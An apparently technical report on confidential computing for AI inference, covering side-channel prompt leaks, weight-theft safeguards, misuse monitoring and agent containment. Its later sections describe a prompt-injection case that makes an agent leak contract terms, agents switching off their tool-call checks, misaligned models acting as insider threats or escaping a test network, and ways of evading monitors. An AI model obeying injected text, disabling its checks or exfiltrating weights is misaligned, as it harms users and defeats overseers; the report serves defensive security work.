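Apple made the boundary a requirement from the start. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* (2024) requires servers to use personal data only to answer the request and to keep none of it afterwards, even in logs or for debugging. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024), an outside review by a security company, judged the design far better than many others. It also pointed out that Apple could not keep its promise to retain nothing if it used the same system to train models, since training inherently retains data.

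In 2026, Apple extended Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres, using NVIDIA GPUs, Intel processors with TDX and Google's Titan security chip. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* states that even with confidential computing, "the inference stack must be designed with privacy and security from the start". A separate CVM that accepts no outside input holds the attested keys, so Apple's design is closest to keeping the key service in a TEE. Another process reads each incoming request first, so a flaw there should expose less. The shared inference software also restarts often, which gives an intruder less time.

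Apple also requires attestation evidence from at least two independent vendors for components that could leak user data, so it does not rely on a single chip maker. It keeps a tamper-evident list of all the Google hardware in the service. Apple introduced the list to counter supply-chain tampering, but it should also hinder the forgeries that TEE.fail made possible, because a key extracted from an unlisted machine would not be on it. Apple planned to phase in the full protections during a preview in the summer of 2026.

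In the move to Google, Apple changed the processor, the accelerator and the operator of the building, but kept its five core requirements for the service. For a company with Apple's resources, a service designed around the boundary proved easier to move to new hardware than the order of the four levels would suggest. However, Apple didn't have to redesign any chips, because it could choose ones that already had the features it needed.

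Google's and Meta's systems fall between a fresh design and a retrofit. Google built a protected service for models it already ran elsewhere, and its customers depend on one company for both the chips and the machines, whereas Apple's arrangement involves several vendors. Meta had an unusual starting point because WhatsApp already encrypted messages between users end to end. Meta's servers had no readable copies of those messages, so engineers had no existing system for logging or caching their text to take apart.

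Cohere's Model Vault is the clearest example of a retrofit. Data stays encrypted until it reaches the CVM, and Intel's attestation service compares each machine with reference values that Cohere registered. Cohere says every answer comes with an attestation report, but Kerner notes that it is unclear whether verification happens for each request or only when the machine starts. A report that arrives with the answer comes too late for the customer to withhold the prompt. Until Cohere publishes its source code, customers can confirm that they are using the approved version but cannot check whether it keeps logs.

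Cohere's retrofit was also easier than most would be. Model Vault already gave each customer a dedicated deployment, so Cohere's engineers did not have to route encrypted prompts among machines shared by different customers or keep those customers' caches separate. OpenAI, which Miller reports was testing private inference in November 2026, runs a large shared service and would have to solve both problems.

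## Prompts and outputs that leak from inside the boundary

A service that decrypts prompts only inside the TEE can still reveal them to the host, because encryption hides the contents of memory but not which parts of it a program reads. An earlier attack on a spell checker in SGX exploited this by watching the memory bus. In 2026, researchers reconstructed a language model's prompts from its memory accesses using only software on the host.

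### How a tokenizer reveals its text

A tokenizer converts a prompt by looking up each word fragment in turn in its vocabulary, a table that gives every fragment a number. Each entry has its own place in memory, which stays the same until the program restarts, so someone who knows the vocabulary and can see which entries the tokenizer reads can work out the text. The vocabulary is rarely secret, even when the weights are, because companies often build on public models.

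The host can observe these reads because it still manages the machine's memory and shares the processor's caches with the CVM. TDX lets the host temporarily block a page of the CVM's memory, and the host then detects when the CVM next needs that page. The cache state narrows the access to 64 bytes, which leaves only a few candidate fragments.

In *TDXRay*, Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues (2026) ran llama.cpp, a popular open-source inference program, in a TDX virtual machine and watched it from the host to reconstruct the prompts. They used the 1-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 3.2 and Google's Gemma 3, and gave each model 500 one-sentence questions, once each. They scored each reconstruction by how many characters they would have to change to get the original. The average similarity was 91.5% for Llama and 94.2% for Gemma, and more than half of the reconstructions matched the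 prompt exactly. In a second test, with invented personal profiles, they recovered complete credit card details from 79.2% of the prompts to Llama and 93.6% of those to Gemma.

The attacker first has to find the vocabulary table in the guest's memory. This search took about six hours for Llama 3.2 and required sending prompts to the service, and the accuracy figures assume that it succeeded. After that, the attacker needed to observe each prompt only once. Tokenizing a question under observation took an average of 62 milliseconds with Llama and 346 with Gemma, so a user would hardly notice the delay. However, the virtual machine had only one processor core, and a server handling many prompts at once might be harder to observe.

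A GPU in confidential mode does not prevent the attack, because the lawyer's prompt could leak before reaching the GPU. Hornetz and colleagues report on the project's website that the attack affected all three Xeon processors they tested. They did not test AMD's SEV-SNP, which has different interfaces, although other researchers have demonstrated cache attacks on AMD's designs. In November 2025, Hornetz's team notified Intel and six companies that rely on confidential computing for private inference, including Apple, Meta and OpenAI.

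Intel's threat model for TDX excludes this kind of side channel. *TDXRay* (2026) reports Intel's reply that software inside the TEE can prevent the attack by following its side-channel guidance. That leaves the fix to whoever maintains the tokenizer. Hornetz and colleagues also propose hardware changes, such as letting the guest's and the host's copies of an address coexist in the cache, but customers would have to wait for new processors.

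### Skipped computations and generated text

Most of a model's arithmetic uses the same weights whatever the prompt, so its memory accesses reveal little about the prompt. But some serving programs save time by skipping neurons that are inactive for a given token, so the weights they read depend on the text.

In *SparSEEty*, Jo, Park and colleagues (2026) demonstrated an attack on this optimization inside a TEE. They ran PowerInfer, a serving program that skips inactive neurons, on the CPU inside a TDX virtual machine. From the host, they recorded when the program read the weights of selected neurons. They then used their own copy of the model to guess each next word and check whether it would have activated the same neurons. Watching 100 neurons was enough to recover both prompts and answers from five models with 6.7 to 8 billion parameters. The reconstructions scored above 0.95 on BLEU,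 which measures overlap between word sequences from 0 to 1. Monitoring slowed inference by 3.7% to 7.2%.

Because the method is biased toward likely words, its mistakes can look plausible. In one reconstruction that used fewer neurons, "19 April 1984" became "19 April 2001". An attacker could learn what the lawyer's contract was about but still get a date wrong.

The attacker needs the model's weights but does not need to send the service any prompts. Private fine-tuning offered little protection in the researchers' tests. Running the whole model on a GPU would stop the attack. Turning off the optimization would also stop it, but could reduce speed by up to half. Splitting the work is a less reliable defense. When the researchers could observe only the less active half of the neurons, they still perfectly recovered the text from three models, but recovered almost nothing from a fourth.

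Answers can also leak when the program converts the model's tokens back into text, since this requires another table lookup on the CPU. Weiss, Konstantinov and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Detokenization Leaks* on ordinary laptops and desktops, not against a TEE. Their attacker was an unprivileged program sharing a processor core with the model. In a controlled test on a desktop, it reconstructed the opening of an answer in about 62% of cases, but this fell to 30% with OpenClaw, a popular agent that runs on the user's machine. A hostile host has more control over a CVM than such a program has over the model, so the result is a reason to protect this step in a TEE too. Hornetz and colleagues think their own method could extend to answers.

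### Message sizes and timing

Encryption usually leaves the length of a message visible, so an observer on the network can learn something about a prompt without access to the server. *OTRO* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a prompt's length reveals to someone who knows the prompt is one of 20,000 real ones. Length alone reduced the uncertainty from 14.29 bits to 5.54, equivalent to about 47 equally likely candidates. For prompts longer than 500 bytes, about two candidates remained.

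Real attackers seldom have such a list, and the length of an encrypted request cannot reveal the wording of an unknown document. But an opposing party who already had the lawyer's contract could use that length to test whether the lawyer had submitted it.

An observer can infer the length of an answer from the time it takes to generate. *PAGE404* (2026) reports that inference time grew linearly with the number of tokens in a test of 20 prompts on Gemma 3, with one request at a time. This growth results from how models generate text, so running the model in a TEE does not change it. Chat services also tend to send answers in pieces, and Weiss and colleagues cite research that recovered outputs from the lengths of these encrypted pieces. Hornetz and colleagues cite work by Carlini and Nasr that inferred the topic of a conversation from response times.

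Some optimizations make response times reveal more. In speculative decoding, the service guesses several tokens ahead and then checks them, so predictable text arrives faster. Jo and colleagues cite a study that extracted information about prompts from the pattern of right and wrong guesses. A KV cache shared between customers also leaks information through timing, because a prompt that begins like a recent one gets a quicker answer. Another customer can use this to test guesses about what the lawyer wrote.

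A provider can pad messages to standard sizes, send the answer in equal blocks at regular intervals, and give each customer a separate cache. Padding uses little bandwidth. Hiding the timing adds more overhead, because the service has to hold back answers that are ready and recompute text it could have reused from a shared cache.

### Making lookups independent of the prompt

The simplest way to hide a lookup is to read the entire table every time, but this is slow because tokenizer tables have hundreds of thousands of entries. Oblivious RAM (ORAM) provides the same secrecy with fewer reads. It rearranges the data so that the addresses a program accesses reveal nothing about which entries it looked up.

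Hornetz and colleagues tried an ORAM that arranges the table as a tree. Each lookup took 53 to 369 times as long, but still only microseconds, so they considered the overhead acceptable for short prompts. Lee and colleagues disagree, because when they put a similar design in a complete tokenizer, the tokenizer ran 19.3 times slower and users waited on average 3.1 times as long for the first token. Much of the disagreement is probably because Hornetz and colleagues timed individual lookups, while Lee and colleagues' tokenizer reads its tables 15 to 20 times per token.

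OTRO, the system that Lee and colleagues built, uses an older design called square-root ORAM. It works as follows:

1. The program stores the table in a secret random order, along with some dummy entries.
2. For each lookup, it scans a short list of the entries it has already read.
3. If the entry is not on the list, the program reads it from the table and adds it to the list. If the entry is there, the program reads an unused dummy instead.
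4. When the list is full, the program shuffles the whole table again.

The host therefore sees one fresh, random-looking address per lookup, even if the prompt repeats a word. But the shuffling made the tokenizer 114 times slower than an unprotected one, compared with 3.6 times slower without shuffling.

A tokenizer's tables never change while it runs, so OTRO can keep several copies in different orders and shuffle one in the background while another serves lookups. It also splits long prompts into chunks, so the GPU can start on one chunk while the CPU tokenizes the next.

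Lee and colleagues tested OTRO in a TDX virtual machine with an NVIDIA H100. With 2,000-word prompts, three of their four models took 1.8 to 2.1 times as long to produce the first token as they did without protection, although the wait was still only about 260 milliseconds. With 100,000-word prompts, the wait for those models was 2% to 4% shorter than without protection. Under heavy load, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model kept at least 98% of its throughput. OTRO needed 1.2 to 2.4 GB of extra memory. Protecting the conversion of tokens back to text added less than 1% to the time per token.

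The apparent speed-up on long prompts comes from the chunking, which the unprotected system in the comparison did not use. Tokenizing accounts for 3% to 10% of the wait in an unprotected system, so if both systems used chunking, the protected one would probably be slightly slower. The fourth model, a 4-billion-parameter Gemma, remained 1.4 to 1.9 times slower to start on prompts longer than 16,000 words because its GPU work finished too quickly to hide the time spent shuffling.

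OTRO can be added to existing software without redesigning or retraining the model. Lee and colleagues replaced the lookups in Hugging Face's Tokenizers library, extended vLLM to handle chunks, and got the same tokens as before. They had to turn off two shortcuts in the library whose behavior depends on the prompt. Many applications use either this library or llama.cpp, so fixing both could protect a large share of services, though llama.cpp would need its own version of OTRO.

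The retrofit also leaves some information exposed. OTRO hides the tables but not the small working area where the tokenizer joins characters into larger fragments, and activity there can hint at the length of each word. Lee and colleagues treat this as no worse than revealing the prompt's length. That seems optimistic, because a sequence of word lengths can identify a text better than its total length does. Preventing this leak would require rewriting the tokenizing procedure.

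### An agent's request outside the TEE

An agent is a system in which a language model plans several steps, uses outside tools and keeps notes for later. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026), a survey of confidential computing for agents, found good evidence that TEEs can protect a single model's inference, but much less evidence that they can protect memory, tools and cooperation between agents.

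Suppose the lawyer asks an agent to compare the contract with the firm's earlier ones, look up the other party in a company register, and have a specialist agent review the tax clause. The model and the prompt are inside a TEE, but each step sends data outside it.

| Step | What leaves the agent's TEE | What would need attestation | State of the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | The search query | The document index and its search program | Confidential databases exist; an attested index for agents is a proposal |
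| Long-term memory | Notes for later sessions | The program that decrypts the notes, plus proof that they are current | Partial protection |
| Tool call | The other party's name and any login details | The tool's server | Omega checks calls before they leave; attested servers have no standard |
| Second agent | The tax clause and instructions | The second agent and every service it uses | Prototypes for direct links; longer chains are unsolved |

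To retrieve documents, an agent typically converts the question into a list of numbers and searches a database for documents with similar numbers. If the database is outside the TEE, its operator can see both the query and the firm's documents. Forough and colleagues write that no deployed confidential computing framework protects these databases. They propose running the database in a TEE and requiring attestation before each retrieval, but nobody has yet combined the two. Such a system would also have to control which users can see which documents. A small firm might avoid the problem by keeping its index in the same CVM as the agent, although the host could still see which parts of the index the agent read.

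An agent can keep its long-term memory secret by encrypting it before the host stores it, but the host can later return an old copy. Even a correctly attested agent might then rely on a copy that predates the client's latest instructions. To detect this, the agent needs a version counter that the host cannot reset, and many TEE deployments do not provide one.

A tool call has to send data outside the boundary, because the company register can't look up a company without its name. Attesting the register's server would help only if the server ran in a TEE and the lawyer could check that its code kept no logs. Otherwise, the agent can only limit what it sends. Omega, a working research system built on AMD's SEV-SNP and NVIDIA's confidential GPUs, checks every tool call against a written policy inside the TEE. Such a policy could let the agent send the company's name but not the text of the contract.

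Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which lets any server claim any permission without proof. A proposed extension, AttestMCP, adds proof of a server's permissions and authenticates its messages. Agents still have no standard way to check that an MCP server runs in a TEE. Attestation also cannot show that a tool's answer is true, or prevent prompt injection, in which text in a document or reply causes the model to disclose data.

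The tax agent may run in another company's TEE. The lawyer's agent can check that TEE's attestation before sending the clause, and Omega supports such checks. But if the tax agent passes the clause to a third service, the lawyer has to trust that the tax agent checked that service properly. No current TEE design can combine these separate checks into one proof for the lawyer. BlockA2A, another research system, records agents' actions on a blockchain, which helps establish afterwards who handled the data. Even a complete chain of attestations would show only which programs ran, not whether each agent did only what the lawyer had asked for.

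Agents on the same machine could instead share protected memory if the processor supports it. A prototype called CAEC allows this on Arm's CCA, using up to 209 times fewer processor cycles than exchanging encrypted data through the hypervisor. AMD's SEV-SNP encrypts each virtual machine with its own key, so it would need new hardware to support such sharing.

Even if every step ran in an attested TEE, the host could see which services the agent contacted, when, and how often. If the lawyer's agent contacted a merger-filing service late one evening, an observer could guess, without decrypting anything, that a deal was close.

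## Protecting weights, detecting misuse and containing models

Someone who steals a model's weights can run the whole model without the provider's restrictions or monitoring, whereas a leaked prompt harms one customer. The trusted boundary helps most against weight theft. A trusted execution environment (TEE) does much less to help model owners catch customers who misuse a model or stop the model itself from doing damage, and it can even hinder those efforts.

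### What RAND's top security levels require

RAND, a US research organisation, interviewed 32 experts for *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) and defined five security levels by the attackers each should withstand. Security level 3 (SL3) covers criminal groups and dishonest employees. SL4 covers most standard operations by leading state hacking groups, and SL5 covers the few operations that the most capable states give top priority. The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) compares such an operation to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion.

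SL4 calls for confidential computing "when available" and sets conditions for it:

- The TEE resists physical attacks.
- The key that encrypts the weights originates inside the TEE and stays there.
- The TEE runs only code that the owner has audited and signed in advance, and that code outputs nothing except the model's responses.

Today's products do not meet the first condition because their makers do not promise protection against physical attacks. A company could configure a confidential virtual machine (CVM) and an NVIDIA GPU perfectly and still fall short of SL4.

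At SL5, the owner has two options. One is a network with no outside connections, from which at most 50 GB of data may leave per month. The other is a new kind of hardware module, based on the devices that protect the internet's most important signing keys. Only the module would store the weights. It could run the model and fine-tune it within limits, but would have no command for exporting the weights. RAND knew of no such device. SecurityWeek reported at the time that the necessary measures could take five years.

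Thiergart and colleagues want the accelerator to control access to its own memory, so the weights stay protected even if the host's processor is compromised. NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs still depend on the processor's TEE to isolate memory and check code. The draft also describes composition attacks, in which an attacker combines permitted operations to get data out. For instance, one operation might copy weights into a buffer and another might send the buffer's contents to the user. A research design called Ascend-CC counters these attacks by using the accelerator's firmware to check the order of operations.

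### Theft routes the boundary leaves open

A TEE used only for inference protects the weights only after they are loaded into it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that training normally leaves an unencrypted copy outside the TEE. The owner can train on hardened servers and destroy that copy afterwards, or train inside a TEE from the start. Training in a TEE can also keep the weights from the owner's staff, but it is slower, by 11% to 24% in Asad and Grunseid's tests.

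Other copies of the weights are just as dangerous. *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, mentions that AI companies sometimes still keep weights on researchers' laptops. Backups may have weaker protection than the servers that run the model. A thief can store even an encrypted copy until the key leaks or someone breaks the encryption. Anyone who can edit the key policy can decrypt the weights without attacking the TEE.

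A competitor may also be able to rebuild a model without its weights by stealing the methods behind it. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) identifies 44 ways to steal these methods. No TEE can enclose all of this knowledge, because it is spread across source code, documents and people's memories, and a short conversation can give some of it away.

An insider or a compromised program could also smuggle the weights out in small pieces, disguised as ordinary output. To prevent this, SL4 requires hardware that limits how much data can leave the protected machines, for example to 5% of the size of the weights per year. For weights of 1 TB, the limit would be 50 GB a year. At about four bytes of text per token, that is

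50 GB ÷ 31.5 million seconds ≈ 1.6 KB per second ≈ 400 tokens per second.

This would be enough for about 20 people receiving 20 tokens per second each. Yin and Wang got more than ten times that throughput from a single B300, although with a much smaller model. The calculation helps explain why RAND's experts disagreed so strongly about output limits. Some considered them extremely useful, and others thought they would severely restrict legitimate use. A limit this strict could suit a laboratory using a model internally, the main case the SL5 draft addresses, but not a public chatbot.

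The limit also gives less protection than the size of the stored file suggests, because a thief doesn't need every bit. Models still work fairly well with only 4 bits per weight, and RAND advises owners to assume that the useful part of the weights is at most a tenth of the size of the stored file. At 50 GB a year, a thief could then steal the useful part of a 1 TB model within two years.

Output limits do even less against distillation, in which an attacker trains a new model to imitate an existing one's answers. The attacker needs relatively little data, since a million answers of 1,000 tokens each come to about 4 GB. The attacker also uses the service as any customer would, so the TEE has nothing to block, and RAND acknowledges that even its SL5 module would not prevent this kind of abuse. The remaining defences are to limit requests per account, add slight noise to the outputs, and look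 for suspicious patterns across many sessions and accounts. Looking for such patterns requires information about customers' prompts, which a confidential service is supposed to hide from the operator.

### How experts ranked confidential computing

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026) is an agenda based on the views of more than 20 experts. Confidential computing ranked fourth in importance, behind a national strategy for deterring theft, better sharing of threat and incident information, and permission frameworks for AI agents.

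The researchers began with five interviews, which helped them list 60 possible projects. Fourteen people then attended a workshop, where they proposed more projects and rated each one's importance from 1 to 5. To reflect the wording of the scoring guide, the researchers converted these ratings to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100 before averaging them. Seven other experts estimated the effort each project would take, and the researchers counted existing efforts in each area. They calculated cost-effectiveness as

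average importance ÷ (average effort × (existing efforts + 1)).

Confidential computing scored 42.73 for importance, and the experts agreed about it more than about any of the other 19 projects with published scores. Its cost-effectiveness score was 0.02, the lowest of the 20. "Cost" here means difficulty rather than money, and the formula gives a low score to any area where many groups are already working, so the result doesn't make confidential computing a poor choice. The score is more useful to a funder choosing a new project than to a company deciding whether to use existing TEEs.

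A small change in the votes could have changed confidential computing's exact rank. Eleven raters would produce a score of 42.73 if four gave the top rating and seven gave the next one down. If that is how they voted, one rater switching between those two ratings would have moved confidential computing up to first place or down to tenth. The raters' agreement that it matters is therefore better evidence than its rank.

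Several of the agenda's authors have a financial interest in its recommendations. Gil Gekker, Dan Lahav and Omer Nevo work for Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, which sells the kind of security testing and auditing the agenda recommends. Lahav and Nevo own shares in the company, and its researchers helped design the study. Another author, Everett Smith, co-founded a company that makes monitoring tools for AI agents. RAND gave the disclosure to independent reviewers and asked them to look for bias.

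The disclosure doesn't list confidential computing among the recommendations that could benefit Irregular. However, Irregular wrote *Confidential Inference Systems* with Anthropic, and two of the agenda's authors, Lahav and RAND's Sella Nevo, also worked on RAND's 2024 report. All three documents favour confidential computing, but they come from overlapping groups, so they should not count as independent support.

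Gekker and colleagues also list what keeps companies from moving from demonstrations to real services. Managing keys for many machines is complex, and attestation is hard to fit into automated software release systems. Companies also lack monitoring tools that preserve confidentiality, and are unsure how to investigate an incident when they cannot look inside the TEE.

### Detecting abuse without reading prompts

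Providers of frontier models usually run separate classifiers that check prompts and answers for misuse. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes this as standard practice, because training a model to refuse harmful requests does not stop all misuse. On an ordinary service, an employee can read a flagged conversation, suspend the account and look for related ones. If encryption ends inside the TEE, the provider can do only as much of this as the program in the TEE allows.

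**Classifiers inside the TEE.** One solution is to make the classifier part of the attested program, so every prompt has to pass through it. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, suggests sending flagged text to a second private system, which would decide how to moderate it under its own published rules, so no employee would need to see the text.

The classifier can run without slowing the service much. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a small classifier that reads a model's activations, the intermediate values the model computes for each token. It caught 93.1% of harmful passages, while a language model that read the text caught 72.7%. Throughput fell by only 0.6%, although the classifier needed an extra GPU. The paper does not report a test in a TEE, where data takes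 longer to move between GPUs.

They set the classifier to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions. A service with 100,000 harmless sessions a day could therefore flag up to 5,000 of them. The lawyer's session might be one of these if the contract covered a security test and described how the testers would break in. If employees reviewed every flagged conversation, these customers would lose the confidentiality they were promised. A higher threshold for flagging would protect more of them but miss more abuse.

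**Limited attested reports.** The TEE can instead release a short report about a conversation but not its text. *Auditor in a Box* proposes running an open-source language model in a TEE as the monitor. Its "ZDR-lite" scheme, a relaxed form of zero data retention, would let an AI company monitor for safety and let outsiders verify the limits on what the company looks for.

How much a report reveals depends on its format. A choice among eight categories reveals at most three bits per conversation, whereas a written summary could repeat the contract's main terms. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) presents a system that trains its model not to quote private text and checks the output for indirect leaks. It uses models with 7 to 9 billion parameters so that the model, the monitor and a paraphrasing program fit on one H100. Even yes-or-no reports are risky if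 the operator can keep asking, since 20 well-chosen questions can distinguish about a million possibilities. The policy therefore has to limit both the number of questions and the length of each answer.

**User-side checks.** A third approach is to check the prompt on the user's device before encrypting it. The provider learns nothing unless the device sends an alert. But a determined attacker can remove the check, connect with different software, or test prompts against a copy of the classifier until one gets through. User-side methods are better suited to access control. Gloria Z gives the example of a cryptographic proof of age from an independent identity checker, which would let the provider confirm a person's age without having to link their identity to their prompts.

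| Method | What the provider learns | Who can change the rules | How an investigation would work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier in the TEE | Whether it blocked a request, if the program reports that | Provider, by releasing a new measured version | From counts and account records, unless the TEE saves flagged text |
| Limited attested report | A category or short answer | Provider or auditor, within the attested policy | From the report, plus any text the policy allows investigators to see |
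| User-side check | Nothing, or an alert | App developer, and in practice the user | From evidence on the suspect's own device |

How far the provider can change the rules of any program in the TEE depends on what the measurement covers. If the classifier's threshold is in a settings file outside the measurement, the provider can widen the monitoring without changing the attestation. Gloria Z notes that Trail of Bits' audit of WhatsApp's system paid particular attention to such gaps. But if the measurement covers everything, the provider must release a new version whenever it learns of a new attack. If the provider also publishes the classifier so that customers can inspect it, attackers can study it too.

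For investigations, the TEE could encrypt and save flagged conversations, and release the key only if both the provider and an outside auditor agree. This would preserve evidence, but it is incompatible with Apple's promise to keep nothing after answering a request. Detecting distillation also conflicts with that promise, because the service has to keep some information about earlier sessions.

A regulator who distrusts the provider must also consider that the host can start a second CVM that runs the model without any classifier, which attestations from the monitored CVM will not reveal. Gloria Z calculates that hiding 1% of a 10,000-GPU data centre would allow 10²⁴ operations in about 100 days, reaching the strict threshold in a proposed treaty on AI development. To rule this out, an inspector would have to account for every chip, perhaps by measuring power use or network traffic.

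### A TEE does not confine the model

A TEE keeps the host from seeing the data inside, but it does not keep the program inside from sending data out or taking harmful actions. Gloria Z gives the example of someone who runs an OpenClaw agent in an AWS Nitro Enclave and verifies that it is the right program. The agent then sends its prompts to Anthropic's Claude, which runs outside the enclave, so Anthropic receives the user's data even though the enclave is working correctly.

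The host can still cut the network connection or shut the agent down, but it can't read the agent's memory or encrypted traffic. A TEE blocks the security team along with dishonest employees, so an operator who suspects a problem has fewer ways to investigate it. Confidentiality can therefore make containment harder unless the attested program includes its own controls and logs.

Attestation identifies the code and, if the measurement includes them, the weights. It doesn't show how the model will behave, because the same model can act safely on one input and harmfully on another. In a prompt injection attack, for example, the other party could hide a sentence in the contract telling the lawyer's agent to include terms from earlier contracts in its next web search. The model receives the lawyer's request and the contract as one sequence of tokens, and may treat the hidden sentence as an instruction.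 If it does, the agent encrypts the search as usual and sends the firm's confidential terms to an outside server. The attestation remains valid because the program hasn't changed.

Thiergart and colleagues write that no existing method reliably detects prompt injections written by sophisticated attackers. A safer design assumes that some injections will succeed and limits what the agent can do. A TEE does not itself impose these limits, but a separate program can, by checking every tool call against fixed rules, as the research system Omega does. An agent that can run its own code might switch this program off. Placing the program in a separate TEE, or at a higher privilege level in the same CVM, would protect it from the agent and let outsiders verify the rules.

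A model could also attack the machines that run it, on an intruder's orders or on its own. Gekker and colleagues point out that agents often have a trusted employee's access but can work much faster and run thousands of attempts in parallel. Thiergart and colleagues treat misaligned models as a kind of insider threat. Their first draft leaves specific countermeasures to later versions, but many of its defences against states would also help against such models. For example, a hardware limit on outgoing data works the same way whether a spy or the model is trying to send out the weights.

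A model can also do harm when a different boundary fails, such as the one around a test environment. Suppose a company tests a model's hacking skills in a simulation that should be closed off from the internet, but a mistake in the settings leaves the test machines connected. The model might then break into real systems that it mistakes for part of the test.

A TEE would probably not prevent such a break-in, because the host usually controls the network connection and the measurement is the same whether or not the connection is open. RAND's SL4 includes a simple test that could reveal a connection left open by mistake, in which a program inside the protected environment repeatedly tries to reach the internet.

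### Requirements to settle before designing the TEE

Resistance to physical attack has to be planned first because it depends on the chip. Thiergart and colleagues advise AI companies to approach accelerator makers while the chips are still being designed, since security features take years to develop. A company that expects to need SL4 or SL5 protection cannot add it later by changing its software.

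The owner also has to decide before training whether its own staff may have access to the weights, because encrypting the finished model does not protect copies that someone has already made. An output limit requires an early estimate of how many people will use the model, and it can affect where training takes place. Under the SL5 draft, large amounts of data would have to be moved between sites on encrypted disks, which might rule out spreading a training run across several data centres.

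Misuse monitoring can start with a simple classifier that improves over time, but the designers first need to reserve memory for it and decide what information may leave the TEE. A provider that promises customers that no report about their prompts will ever leave the TEE cannot add reporting later without breaking that promise. Before the first serious incident, the provider also needs a way to preserve evidence, because it cannot recover a conversation that the TEE has already deleted.

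Containment rules can change more freely, since operators will keep learning which tools an agent should be allowed to use. But the design must send all outgoing traffic through a single point that the agent cannot bypass. If the agent can open its own encrypted connections, the operator can enforce a new rule only by cutting off the network entirely.
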